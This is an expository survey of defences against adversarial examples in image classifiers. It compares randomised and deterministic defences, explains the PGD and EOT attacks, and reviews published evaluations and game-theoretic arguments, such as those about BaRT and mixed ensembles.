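# Deterministic Defences against Adversarial Examples

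## Adversarial examples and the ways a defence can be random or deterministic

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the photograph correctly gives it a different label. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, reports adversarial examples against spam filters from 2004. It credits two groups with independently finding, in 2013, how to produce them for neural networks by using the model's gradients.

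A defence is anything a developer adds to a model, its training or its inputs to make such attacks harder. Some defences use new random numbers for each classification, so the same photograph can get different labels. Others always give the same label to the same input. Researchers disagree about whether the randomness protects the model or only makes its protection hard to measure. Part of the disagreement is about words, because "deterministic" can mean at least three things here, and defences that are deterministic in different senses can label the same input differently.

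### What an attacker may do, and what a defender can show

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, counts x′ as an adversarial example for x if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between the two is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The changes that ε allows depend on how distance is measured. In the L-infinity norm, the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, a common limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance and the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so both let an attacker concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

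Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers have no reason to respect such limits. They keep the limits because they make robustness well defined, and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and the defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may include confidence scores or only the final label. Most of the argument over randomness concerns the white-box case, where researchers make one exception to full knowledge. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the random draws a defence makes at test time, but not the draws themselves.

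Carlini and colleagues consider that exception fair if the secret meets two conditions, which they take from cryptography's treatment of keys. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily, and nobody must be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh random draws meet both conditions, but a single random vector chosen once and added to every output of the network does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A defence that always reuses one set of draws looks more like the fixed vector, and the cautious assumption is that a white-box attacker knows the draws.

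Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so this figure is only an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them scored well because their gradients misled the attack while adversarial examples remained nearby, an effect called gradient masking. They broke six of these seven defences completely and the other partially by using better attacks.

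A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the prediction for a given input. Certificates give a lower bound on robustness. If a model classifies 40% of the test inputs correctly and with a certificate, no attack within that radius can push its accuracy on the test set below 40%. The model's true accuracy under the worst possible attack lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy against the attacks tried so far, and the gap between those two can be wide. A certified prediction can still be wrong, and Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof about one set of test images does not cover any other image.

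### PGD, and EOT as PGD on an average

Random testing is a poor way to find worst cases. If a system fails once in a billion trials, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Attackers therefore search for failures, and their standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the usual benchmark. Let L(x, y) be the model's loss on input x, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. The L-infinity version of the attack runs as follows.

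1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. (Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights; here the weights stay put.)
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, so that the loss rises.
4. Wherever a pixel has left the permitted range, return it to the nearest permitted value.
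5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often a hundred times or more, then begin again from other random points and keep the worst result.

Steps 2 to 4 make up one formula, in which Π stands for the return to the permitted region:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would bring it to 0.54, but the projection returns it to 0.53. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes one step of the full size ε.

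PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point, because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. For a deterministic network with usable gradients, their experiment is decent evidence in PGD's favour, but not proof.

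Step 2 works poorly against a randomised defence because each pass through the model uses a new draw and gives a new gradient, so a step that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), was first used on a different problem. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make physical objects that would fool a classifier from many angles and in many kinds of light. They optimised the average result over random viewpoints, drawing new ones throughout the optimisation. Their best-known example was a 3D-printed turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in two.

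Athalye, Carlini and Wagner turned the same method on defences, putting the defence's own random draws in the place of the camera angles. What makes it work is that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ Eᵣ[ L(x, y; r) ] = Eᵣ[ ∇L(x, y; r) ]

Here r is the random draw and Eᵣ is the average over draws. In practice, the attacker samples K draws at each step, averages their gradients, and continues with steps 3 and 4 of PGD. EOT therefore needs K times as many gradients as PGD. It remains the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a randomised defence, warns that testers overestimate such defences when the attack does not account for the randomness. It reports PGD with up to 100 steps, 5 restarts and K = 5, which requires up to 2,500 gradients per image, compared with 500 for the same attack on a deterministic model. An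 average over five draws is still noisy, so the tester has to check that a larger K would not have found more adversarial examples.

### The same risk, written for both kinds of classifier

A deterministic classifier is a function f(x), and a randomised one is a function f(x; r), where the defence draws a new r for each prediction. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised classifier as a map from each input to a probability distribution over labels. A deterministic classifier is then the special case in which one label has all the probability.

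Adversarial risk is the expected error when an attacker replaces each input by the worst one within the budget. For a deterministic classifier it is

R(f) = E[ max 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of x, the average E runs over inputs x with their true labels y, and the term 1{…} equals one if the model errs and zero if it does not. For a randomised classifier a probability takes the place of the yes-or-no error:

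R(f) = E[ max Prᵣ{f(x′; r) ≠ y} ]

The maximum is outside the probability, so the attacker must choose x′ before the defence draws r. Suppose r has two equally likely values, and that near some input the attacker can fool the model under the first value only by brightening the image and under the second only by darkening it. The attacker then succeeds half the time, but would always succeed if it could see r before choosing x′.

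Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that in general the adversarial risk of a randomised classifier is never higher than the average adversarial risk of the deterministic classifiers it draws from. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a defender who wants a single deterministic classifier will pick the best available, not an average one. This definition of risk also counts only one try per input, so it measures the long-run error rate and is of little use for assessing an attacker who can resubmit the same image until the classifier gets it wrong.

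### Where the random draws enter

Randomised defences differ in where they add randomness. The simplest change the input. A 2018 defence by Xie and colleagues randomly resizes and pads the image before the network processes it, and others add random noise to the pixels. Some defences add noise inside the network, to its weights or its activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer), or prune a random selection of the activations. A randomised ensemble keeps several trained networks and picks one at random for each prediction, in the hope that a change that fools one network will not fool the others.

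Purification defences add noise to an image and then clean it, aiming to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies two of these. One uses an energy-based model, which scores how likely an input is under the training data, and adjusts the image to improve its score. The other, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. The paper treats the noise added at the start as the only random component of both defences. But it also describes DiffPure's cleaning as the solution of a stochastic differential equation, which normally adds new noise at every step. A claim that diffusion purification is deterministic should therefore specify which random draws were fixed.

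Each of these defences becomes an ordinary deterministic classifier once the random draw r is fixed. With input noise, for instance, fixing r turns a base network h into the classifier that maps x to h(x + r). Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use this to treat input noise, weight noise and randomised ensembles all as a random choice from a collection of deterministic classifiers.

### Three meanings of "deterministic"

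A developer can turn such a collection into a classifier that always gives the same answer for a given input in several ways. One is to pick a single draw d and reuse it for every prediction, which Lucas and colleagues do by resetting the random seed before each prediction. The result, f(x; d), is a fixed-seed version of the defence.

A second route is to average over all the draws and return the most probable label. Randomised smoothing does this with random noise on the input, and it yields a certificate. Despite the method's name, the smoothed classifier is a deterministic function, because each label has a fixed probability under the noise and the most probable label is therefore fixed too. For Gaussian noise on an image, however, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for an ordinary network. In practice, the program takes a vote over a random sample of noisy copies, so the result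 can vary between runs.

The developer can instead use a network that never had any noise. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, can produce such a network.

A toy example shows how a defence can be random in one sense and deterministic in another. The input is a single number, 0.5. The base classifier labels inputs "fox" below 0.3, "cat" from 0.3 to 0.6, and "dog" above 0.6. The defence adds one of three equally likely amounts of noise, which average to zero.

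| Draw r | Noisy input | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.40 | 0.10 | fox |
| +0.15 | 0.65 | dog |
| +0.25 | 0.75 | dog |

The randomised defence answers "dog" two times in three and "fox" one time in three. The exact average is always "dog". A fixed-seed version that happened to keep the first draw is always "fox". Without noise the base classifier answers "cat", a label that the randomised defence never gives for this input. (A network trained from the start without noise would normally be a different function again.)

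When there are only three possible draws, anyone can list them all and compute the average exactly. Sampling is less reliable. A vote over three fresh draws gives "dog" about 74% of the time and "fox" the other 26%, though with 101 draws the chance of the wrong answer falls below one in a thousand. A defence can also mix these meanings of "deterministic". Lucas and colleagues build a version of smoothing that reuses the same set of noise draws for every image and votes over the resulting copies. With one copy, it is a single frozen draw, but with the hundred copies used in the original method, it comes close to the average.

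The distinction also affects which attack to use. A white-box attacker can run plain PGD against a network without noise, or against a fixed-seed version if they know the seed. The exact average is also deterministic, but the attacker can only estimate its gradient, which is itself an average, so testing it still requires EOT. A result about one kind of deterministic classifier therefore does not apply to the others without further argument.

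### What is in dispute

Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust defence, and that the defences they studied owed their protection to other mechanisms, which a deterministic version can reproduce. Pinot and colleagues favour randomised defences on theoretical grounds, because they can bound how much an attacker adds to the ordinary error of a classifier with suitable noise. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a method that disguises the loss values a black-box attacker tries to minimise, has a random and a deterministic version. The deterministic version is the default because an attacker can send the random one the same input until two different outputs appear and learn from the difference.

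When an attack fails against a randomised defence, the defence may have resisted it, or the attack may have followed a bad estimate of the gradient. One question is whether fixing the random draws makes it possible to tell these cases apart, or only produces a different defence that is easier to test. Another is whether removing the randomness raises the worst-case error, and whether the answer changes if the attacker can try repeatedly.

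Convex relaxations prove robustness by enclosing a network's possible outputs in simpler bounds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that they certify a deterministic network directly, whereas randomised defences certify an averaged classifier. The direct proof applies to the function that runs, but NIST lists poor scalability and heavy computation among the limits of formal verification. Randomised smoothing works with almost any network, but its guarantee covers the averaged classifier, which one can usually only estimate by sampling. It is not obvious which gives more protection to a network large enough to be useful.

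## The case for removing randomness

Lucas and colleagues make the fullest argument for deterministic defences. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had already broken many published defences. The group argues that randomness can weaken a defence, because each time an attacker resubmits the same image, the model has another chance to misclassify it. They also argue that randomness is often unnecessary, because versions with fixed noise kept most or all of the measured robustness of the three defences they tested. Finally, they argue that a deterministic model lets a tester check gradient attacks against an exhaustive search of a small part of the permitted region.

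They recommend that developers avoid randomness whenever possible, in both deployment and evaluation, and that anyone who keeps it also evaluate a deterministic analogue. They concede that a smoothed classifier loses its certificate once its noise draws are fixed and known.

The request for a deterministic analogue is easier to accept than the advice against randomness, because a fixed-seed version is often easy to build. If PGD breaks the fixed-seed version but not the random one, the random draws cause the difference, and the tester must then find out whether they remove adversarial examples or only hide them. If PGD performs equally badly against both, something other than randomness is stopping it.

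Lucas and colleagues name three ways randomness hinders a tester. It prevents a quick check of whether the loss changes smoothly around an input. It makes black-box attacks less effective, and testers use these attacks to expose gradient masking because the attacks need no gradients. It also often forces the tester to design a new attack for each kind of randomness, a problem that came up repeatedly between 2018 and 2022.

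### Random resizing and the attack its designers ruled out

Xie, Zhang and colleagues proposed the resizing defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), later presented at ICLR 2018. The defence enlarges an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position in a black square of 331 pixels, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. The network needs no retraining, and its accuracy on images it had classified correctly fell only from 100% to 97.3%. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defence came second of 107 in a competition at NIPS 2017.

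The strongest attacker would try to fool the network under every pattern at once. Xie and colleagues called this "computationally impossible" and tested an attacker who used 21 patterns instead. A strong iterative attack reduced the accuracy of one of their networks, Inception-v3, to 0.6% on those 21 patterns, but accuracy was 62.9% when the defence drew new ones. A one-step attack reduced accuracy on new patterns further, to 32.8%.

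That order should have raised suspicion, because an iterative attack ought to beat a single-step one. Athalye and colleagues list the reverse as a sign of masked gradients, though the comparison is rough here because the two attacks measured distance in different norms. They concluded that the attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns. When they used EOT to draw new patterns throughout the attack, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. They also chose a wrong label for each image in advance and counted a success only if the network gave that label in ten out of ten draws. The attack still succeeded on every image, so many adversarial examples remained despite the resizing.

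Two more randomised defences from the same conference failed in the same study. One, by Guo and colleagues, included transformations that dropped random pixels or rebuilt the image from patches of clean photographs. They thought it "particularly crucial" that the attacker could not see the random draws, and reported accuracy above 60% for their best versions. EOT and approximate gradients reduced that accuracy to 0%. The other defence switched off random activations, and its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each, reduced its accuracy to 0% as well.

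Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) recount in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that new randomised defences kept appearing with weak evaluations, and that Tramèr and three co-authors broke them in 2020. Their adaptive attack succeeded every time against one of these, a 2019 defence by Roth and colleagues.

### What a noisy gradient costs the attacker

Suppose a pixel's mean gradient over all draws is 1 and the noise in a single draw has a standard deviation of 10. Averaging K independent draws divides the noise by √K, so 100 draws reduce it to 1, the same size as the mean gradient. With 100 draws per step, a 100-step attack takes 10,000 gradient computations instead of 100.

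PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient. If the noise is normally distributed, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 100 draws gives the right sign 84% of the time, and averaging 400 draws gives it 98% of the time.

The attacker can take many very small steps with one draw each instead of averaging at every step. Over 10,000 such steps, the pixel will move the right way about 5,400 times and the wrong way about 4,600 times, a net gain of 800 steps, give or take 100. This uses the same number of gradients as averaging, and it works as long as the mean gradient keeps its direction.

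Gao and colleagues found that attacks with small steps often broke randomised defences without EOT. They reran the published attacks on several broken defences with EOT switched off, changing only the number and size of the steps. Against random resizing, the original attack had used 30,000 gradient computations per image, and plain PGD reached the same 100% success with 200. Against the transformations of Guo and colleagues, PGD reached 99% with 1,000 computations instead of 30,000. Most of these defences had too little randomness for an attack to need EOT.

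With more randomness, averaging gradients over several draws began to help. Gao and colleagues compared two attacks against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on pixel values between 0 and 1. Each attack used 1,000 gradients and aimed at a chosen wrong label. The attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of the images, and the one with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%. Many of the first evaluations stopped too soon, so it is too strong to conclude from the early failures that randomness disables gradient attacks. A tester can also stop too soon with a deterministic model, but randomness makes this mistake easier because the attack needs more steps and there is no clear sign of when it has taken enough.

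### The Barrage of Random Transforms

If defences fail for lack of randomness, one response is to add more. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) combined 25 image transformations, including noise, reduced colour precision and changes to the image's frequencies. For each input, the defence (BaRT) picks up to ten and applies them with random settings in random order. An attacker could defeat any one of the transformations used alone, but the researchers hoped that no single perturbation would work against all the combinations.

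NVIDIA's blog post *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* reports results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under attack, the defended network was right 36% of the time, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network, hence the claimed 24-fold improvement. Accuracy without an attack dropped from 76% to 65%. Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX machines, which the post presents as an advantage of the defence. It compares this to cryptography, where breaking a code can be possible in principle as long as it is impractical.

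Comparing the defence to cryptography makes it look stronger than it is. Each extra bit in a cryptographic key doubles the work of guessing it, so a defender can make an attack infeasible with little effort. In the averaging example, the number of draws grows only with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise multiplies the attacker's work by four, and the added noise also reduces the model's accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reject the computation an attack needs as a measure of robustness altogether. In their view, a model is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

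Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) were the first to break BaRT, three years later, in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They could not obtain the original code or weights, so they rebuilt the defence and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their figures therefore do not directly correct the 36%.

Sitawarin and colleagues first examined the approximate gradients in the original evaluation. Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no usable gradient. An attacker can run such a step normally in the forward pass and use the gradient of a smooth substitute in the backward pass, a method known as BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). Raff and colleagues had trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation, but Sitawarin and colleagues found the imitations poor. In images 224 pixels wide,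 the network could not move anything by more than ten pixels, so it could not reproduce a crop. Accuracy under attack was 52% with these substitutes, 36% when the backward pass ignored the transformations, and 25% when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed.

They then built the strongest defence they could from differentiable transformations alone, tuning the settings automatically for robustness, and attacked it with exact gradients. Accuracy on Imagenette was 70.8% under standard EOT and 6.3% under their attack, which averaged the network's raw scores over the draws before computing the loss, gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's shortcut connections, and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. All three changes mattered. Accuracy was 23% with momentum alone and 51% without momentum. The attack needed more than a thousand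 steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas ten are usually enough to get close to the limit on a deterministic model.

| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the better attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Best transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| BaRT, rebuilt | Imagenette | 52.3% | 25.2% |
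| Tuned differentiable transformations | Imagenette | 70.8% | 6.3% |
| Tuned differentiable transformations | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 29.9% |

The last row is a reason for caution, because the better attack gained only four points on CIFAR-10 and the tuned defence seems to offer some protection there. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) also reports 29% for BaRT on CIFAR-10 against a tailored white-box attack, and calls BaRT one of the few defences to hold up. But in the comparison by Sitawarin and colleagues, two deterministic networks with adversarial training kept 45% and 47%. The random transformations reached 41% when adversarial training was added, still below both. On Imagenette, the deterministic networks kept 33% and 37%, while the random transformations with adversarial training kept 9%.

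Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the success of their attack to lower variance in the gradients, and the attacks with less variance were stronger. But some of the improvement might also have appeared against a deterministic network. Attacking a fixed-seed version of the defence with the same loss and momentum would separate that part from the effect of lower variance, which is a practical reason for the deterministic analogue that Lucas and colleagues ask for.

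### Robustness that comes from errors

A better attack can expose a weak defence without explaining why it looked strong. Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for all defences that transform the input at random. They call a model invariant to a transformation if it gives an image the same label with or without the transformation, whatever random values are drawn. Without invariance, the transformation reduces accuracy on ordinary images, so developers usually train the network further on transformed images to make it invariant. But a perfectly invariant model would be as easy to attack as it was without the transformation, because the transformation would never change its labels.

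They work this out in an example with a single number as input. The two classes, −1 and +1, are equally common, and the input x is normally distributed around the value of its class with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and variance σ², where the mean stands for the shift that real transformations cause. Before retraining, the classifier still returns the sign of its input, so it gets many inputs of class −1 wrong. Retraining moves its threshold from 0 to 1, which corrects the shift but not the spread added by the noise. A majority vote over many draws of the noise cancels the spread too, which restores the original classifier.

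With a perturbation budget of 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give the following values.

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

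Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where the noise appears to help and each step that restores accuracy reduces the benefit. They prove that this robustness strictly falls as invariance rises, though only for this Gaussian setting. The middle column shows the usual robust accuracy, which at these values is never higher with noise than with no defence. The surviving share rises only because the noise has already made wrong many of the answers that an attacker could most easily have changed.

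Their experiments on Imagenette show the same trade-off in real networks. They defended a network with up to six of BaRT's transformations and attacked it, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, before and after further training on transformed images. The training raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 or more, an attack aimed at a chosen label almost never worked before the extra training but worked much more often afterwards.

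These experiments used only a small part of BaRT because training a network for all 25 transformations took too much computation. Each prediction was a vote over 500 draws, so the results apply to something close to the exact average and less to a defence that answers from one draw. Gao and colleagues do not conclude that developers should give up randomness. They accept that it hinders an attacker who can send few queries and does not know the transformations, and they do not challenge the certificates of randomised smoothing. They would like defences whose random choices split a task into independent parts, so that an attacker has to defeat each part separately.

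### Deterministic defences mask gradients too

One objection is that many deterministic defences have failed in the same way. Athalye and colleagues studied seven defences with masked gradients and classified only two as having random gradients. The image transformations of Guo and colleagues mixed randomness with steps that have no gradient.

Thermometer encoding masks gradients without using randomness. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Because the encoding changes in jumps, PGD has no gradient to follow. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% under an attack its designers wrote for it, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% with BPDA. They also reduced the accuracy of a version with adversarial training from 80% to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone. The k-Winners-Take-All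 defence, also deterministic, later turned out to mask gradients.

BaRT belongs partly in this group. Its accuracy under attack fell from 52% to 25% because the attack used better gradients for the transformations, while the randomness stayed the same. A fixed-seed BaRT attacked with the same poor gradient substitutes as before could have looked just as robust.

Removing randomness eliminates only one cause of bad measurements, but it makes the others easier to diagnose. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs: one-step attacks beat multi-step ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs, random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss, and raising the perturbation limit brings no more success. Random search results are easier to interpret when the model is deterministic, because any adversarial example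 the search finds will fool the model every time. A randomised model may have misclassified the point through an unlucky draw, so the tester has to query it many more times before drawing a conclusion. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examine defences that inject noise into the network, and warn that the absence of all five signs does not prove that the gradients are sound.

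### Attack suites built for deterministic models

Most developers reuse existing attacks rather than write a new one for every defence. Many use AutoAttack, a standard suite from 2020 that runs four attacks in turn and was designed for deterministic models. To save time, each attack usually stops working on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. This doesn't weaken the test of a deterministic model, which will misclassify the same image every time. But a randomised model may have misclassified the image by chance, so the attack may return an image that rarely fools it.

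Sitawarin and colleagues measured the effect on their tuned defence, which had 89.0% accuracy on Imagenette without an attack. AutoAttack's standard version, with ten draws per gradient, left 85.5%. Its special mode for randomised models, with twenty draws, was weaker still, leaving 88.6%. Their own attack left 6.3%, so a developer who relied on AutoAttack would have reported a nearly useless defence as excellent. Accuracy was still 77.3% when they counted an image as lost if the model got it wrong even once during the standard attack, which is generous to the attacker.

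These results date from 2022 and concern one defence, but testers still have to choose the number of draws themselves. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* averages five draws at each step. If the noise were ten times the size of the signal, that average would have the right sign for a pixel about 59% of the time. Taking a hundred steps would partly make up for these errors, to an extent that depends on the defence.

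## The case for randomised defences

Most of the randomised defences that later attacks broke had relied on noise to spoil the attacker's gradients. The strongest argument for randomness comes from game theory and does not depend on this effect. It assumes the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows everything about the defence except the random draws.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. A pure strategy is a fixed choice, such as "always heads", while a mixed strategy gives each choice a probability. If a player must announce a pure strategy in advance, the opponent can always pick the reply that beats it. Announcing "heads or tails with equal probability" instead lets the player break even on average, whatever the opponent chooses.

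The developer of a defence moves first, committing to a classifier by deploying it, and the attacker studies it before choosing a perturbation. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. Inputs are points on a line. Half belong to class A and lie at 0, and the other half belong to class B and are split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker may move any input by up to 1. The developer has two classifiers. One labels inputs B only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2.

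Without an attack, each classifier is wrong on a quarter of the inputs. Under attack, each is wrong on all of them, because the attacker moves the A inputs to where the classifier answers B, and the B inputs to 0. If the developer instead chooses between the two classifiers by coin toss for each prediction, both still misclassify the B inputs, but only one misclassifies an A input moved left, and only the other misclassifies an A input moved right. The adversarial risk falls from 1 to 3/4.

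Flipping a coin helps only because the developer has no other classifier. A classifier that always answers A would be wrong on half the inputs under any attack, which is better than the coin flip's 3/4. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues later called the benefit of mixing classifiers in this way the "matching penny gap" and worked out when a deterministic classifier can do as well.

### Why no deterministic choice is stable

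A pure Nash equilibrium is a classifier and an attack such that neither player would gain by changing only their own choice. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked in *Randomization matters* whether one exists. One can exist if the attacker incurs no penalty for moving an input. Suppose two classes form equal bell curves on a line, with the decision boundary halfway between them. The attacker pushes every input towards the boundary as far as allowed. The curves move closer together, but halfway is still the best place for the boundary, so neither player would gain by changing.

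Pinot and colleagues dismiss this equilibrium as trivial, because the attacker moves even those inputs that can't cross the boundary or that the model already gets wrong. They study a "regularised adversary" instead, who maximises

adversarial risk − λ · (share of inputs moved)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. (A second version charges for the average distance moved.) The penalty stands for limited computing power, a limit on queries, or the danger of detection.

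This attacker moves only inputs close enough to the boundary to cross it. After the attack, the strip on each side of the boundary contains mostly inputs from the other class, so the developer's best response is to swap the labels in the two strips. The swap creates new boundaries, and the attacker responds with a new attack. Pinot and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists for any λ between 0 and 1, so this process never settles.

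They conclude that no deterministic defence can be proof against every attack. This matters less for a developer who must choose a classifier before the attacker responds. That developer only needs the classifier with the lowest risk under the worst attack on it, which could still be deterministic even without an equilibrium.

Their second theorem compares any deterministic classifier h₁ with a mixture of h₁ and h₂, where h₂ is the best classifier against the best attack on h₁. The mixture uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. It has a strictly lower penalised risk than h₁ alone, provided that α is below 1 and above both λ and 1 − λ.

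The mixture improves on h₁ because an attack on h₁ now works only with probability α. It also creates new targets, inputs on which the attacker can fool h₂ alone. Hitting one of these gains the attacker 1 − α but incurs a penalty of λ. The condition that α is above 1 − λ makes the penalty larger than the gain, so the attacker leaves these inputs alone. If λ is 0.01, h₂ must have less than 1% of the weight, and as λ approaches zero the permitted range of α disappears. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against the usual attacker, who can move inputs without penalty.

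### Letting the attacker randomise too

Meunier and colleagues removed the penalty and allowed both players mixed strategies, so that the attacker can also toss a coin before deciding where to move an input. Against a mixture that the attacker already knows, this brings no advantage, because some fixed perturbation always does as well. It matters when the attacker has to commit first. For any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, they prove that

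inf_μ max_A E[loss] = max_A inf_μ E[loss]

where μ is the developer's mixture, A is the attacker's strategy, and inf is the lowest value that mixtures can approach. On the left, the developer commits first and the attacker replies. On the right, the attacker has to commit without seeing the classifier. The two sides are equal, so a developer with the best mixture loses nothing by revealing it. It follows that approximate equilibria always exist, in which neither player can gain more than some arbitrarily small amount by changing. An exact equilibrium exists whenever some mixture attains the lowest value.

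The best mixture can't be worse than the best deterministic classifier, because a deterministic classifier is a mixture with all its weight on one member. The theorem doesn't settle whether the best mixture is strictly better. Meunier and colleagues showed that an optimal deterministic classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart, but they did not find the exact conditions under which a developer needs randomness. In a test with ten linear classifiers and classes centred three units apart, the best mixture beat the best single classifier only when the attacker's budget was larger than 2, which is enough to move a point most of the way from one class to the other.

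A finite version of the game is easier to solve. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* takes a set of known attacks and defences, builds a table of payoffs from them and finds the best mixture of defences by linear programming. This mixture is optimal only against the attacks in the table.

### The CIFAR-10 result and the attack that undid it

Pinot and colleagues turned their second theorem into a method called Boosted Adversarial Training. They trained one network adversarially, generated adversarial examples against it, and trained a second network on those examples with standard training. The resulting mixture used the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under PGD, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with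 100 classes, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80.

The evaluation was careful. It involved only two networks with known weights, so the average over the random draw could be computed exactly, without the noisy gradient estimates that had misled earlier testers. But PGD on the average loss was the wrong attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that it can miss perturbations that fool one member of an ensemble.

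For example, suppose an attacker may move a point in two dimensions by a distance of 1. Network A misclassifies the point once it has moved 0.9 to the right, network B misclassifies it once it has moved 0.9 upwards, and the defence picks each network half the time. Moving the point 1 to the right fools A, and so fools the defence half the time. But the average of the two networks' gradients points diagonally, and a diagonal move of length 1 takes the point only 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards, which fools neither network.

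A more thorough search doesn't help. If each network's score changes by one per unit of distance, the average logistic loss is 0.60 at the diagonal point and 0.54 at the point that fools A. PGD is designed to maximise the average loss, which here is highest at a harmless point. In line with this, when Dbouk and Shanbhag gave PGD random starting points and ten restarts, the measured accuracy of one mixture rose from 61.1% to 63.0%.

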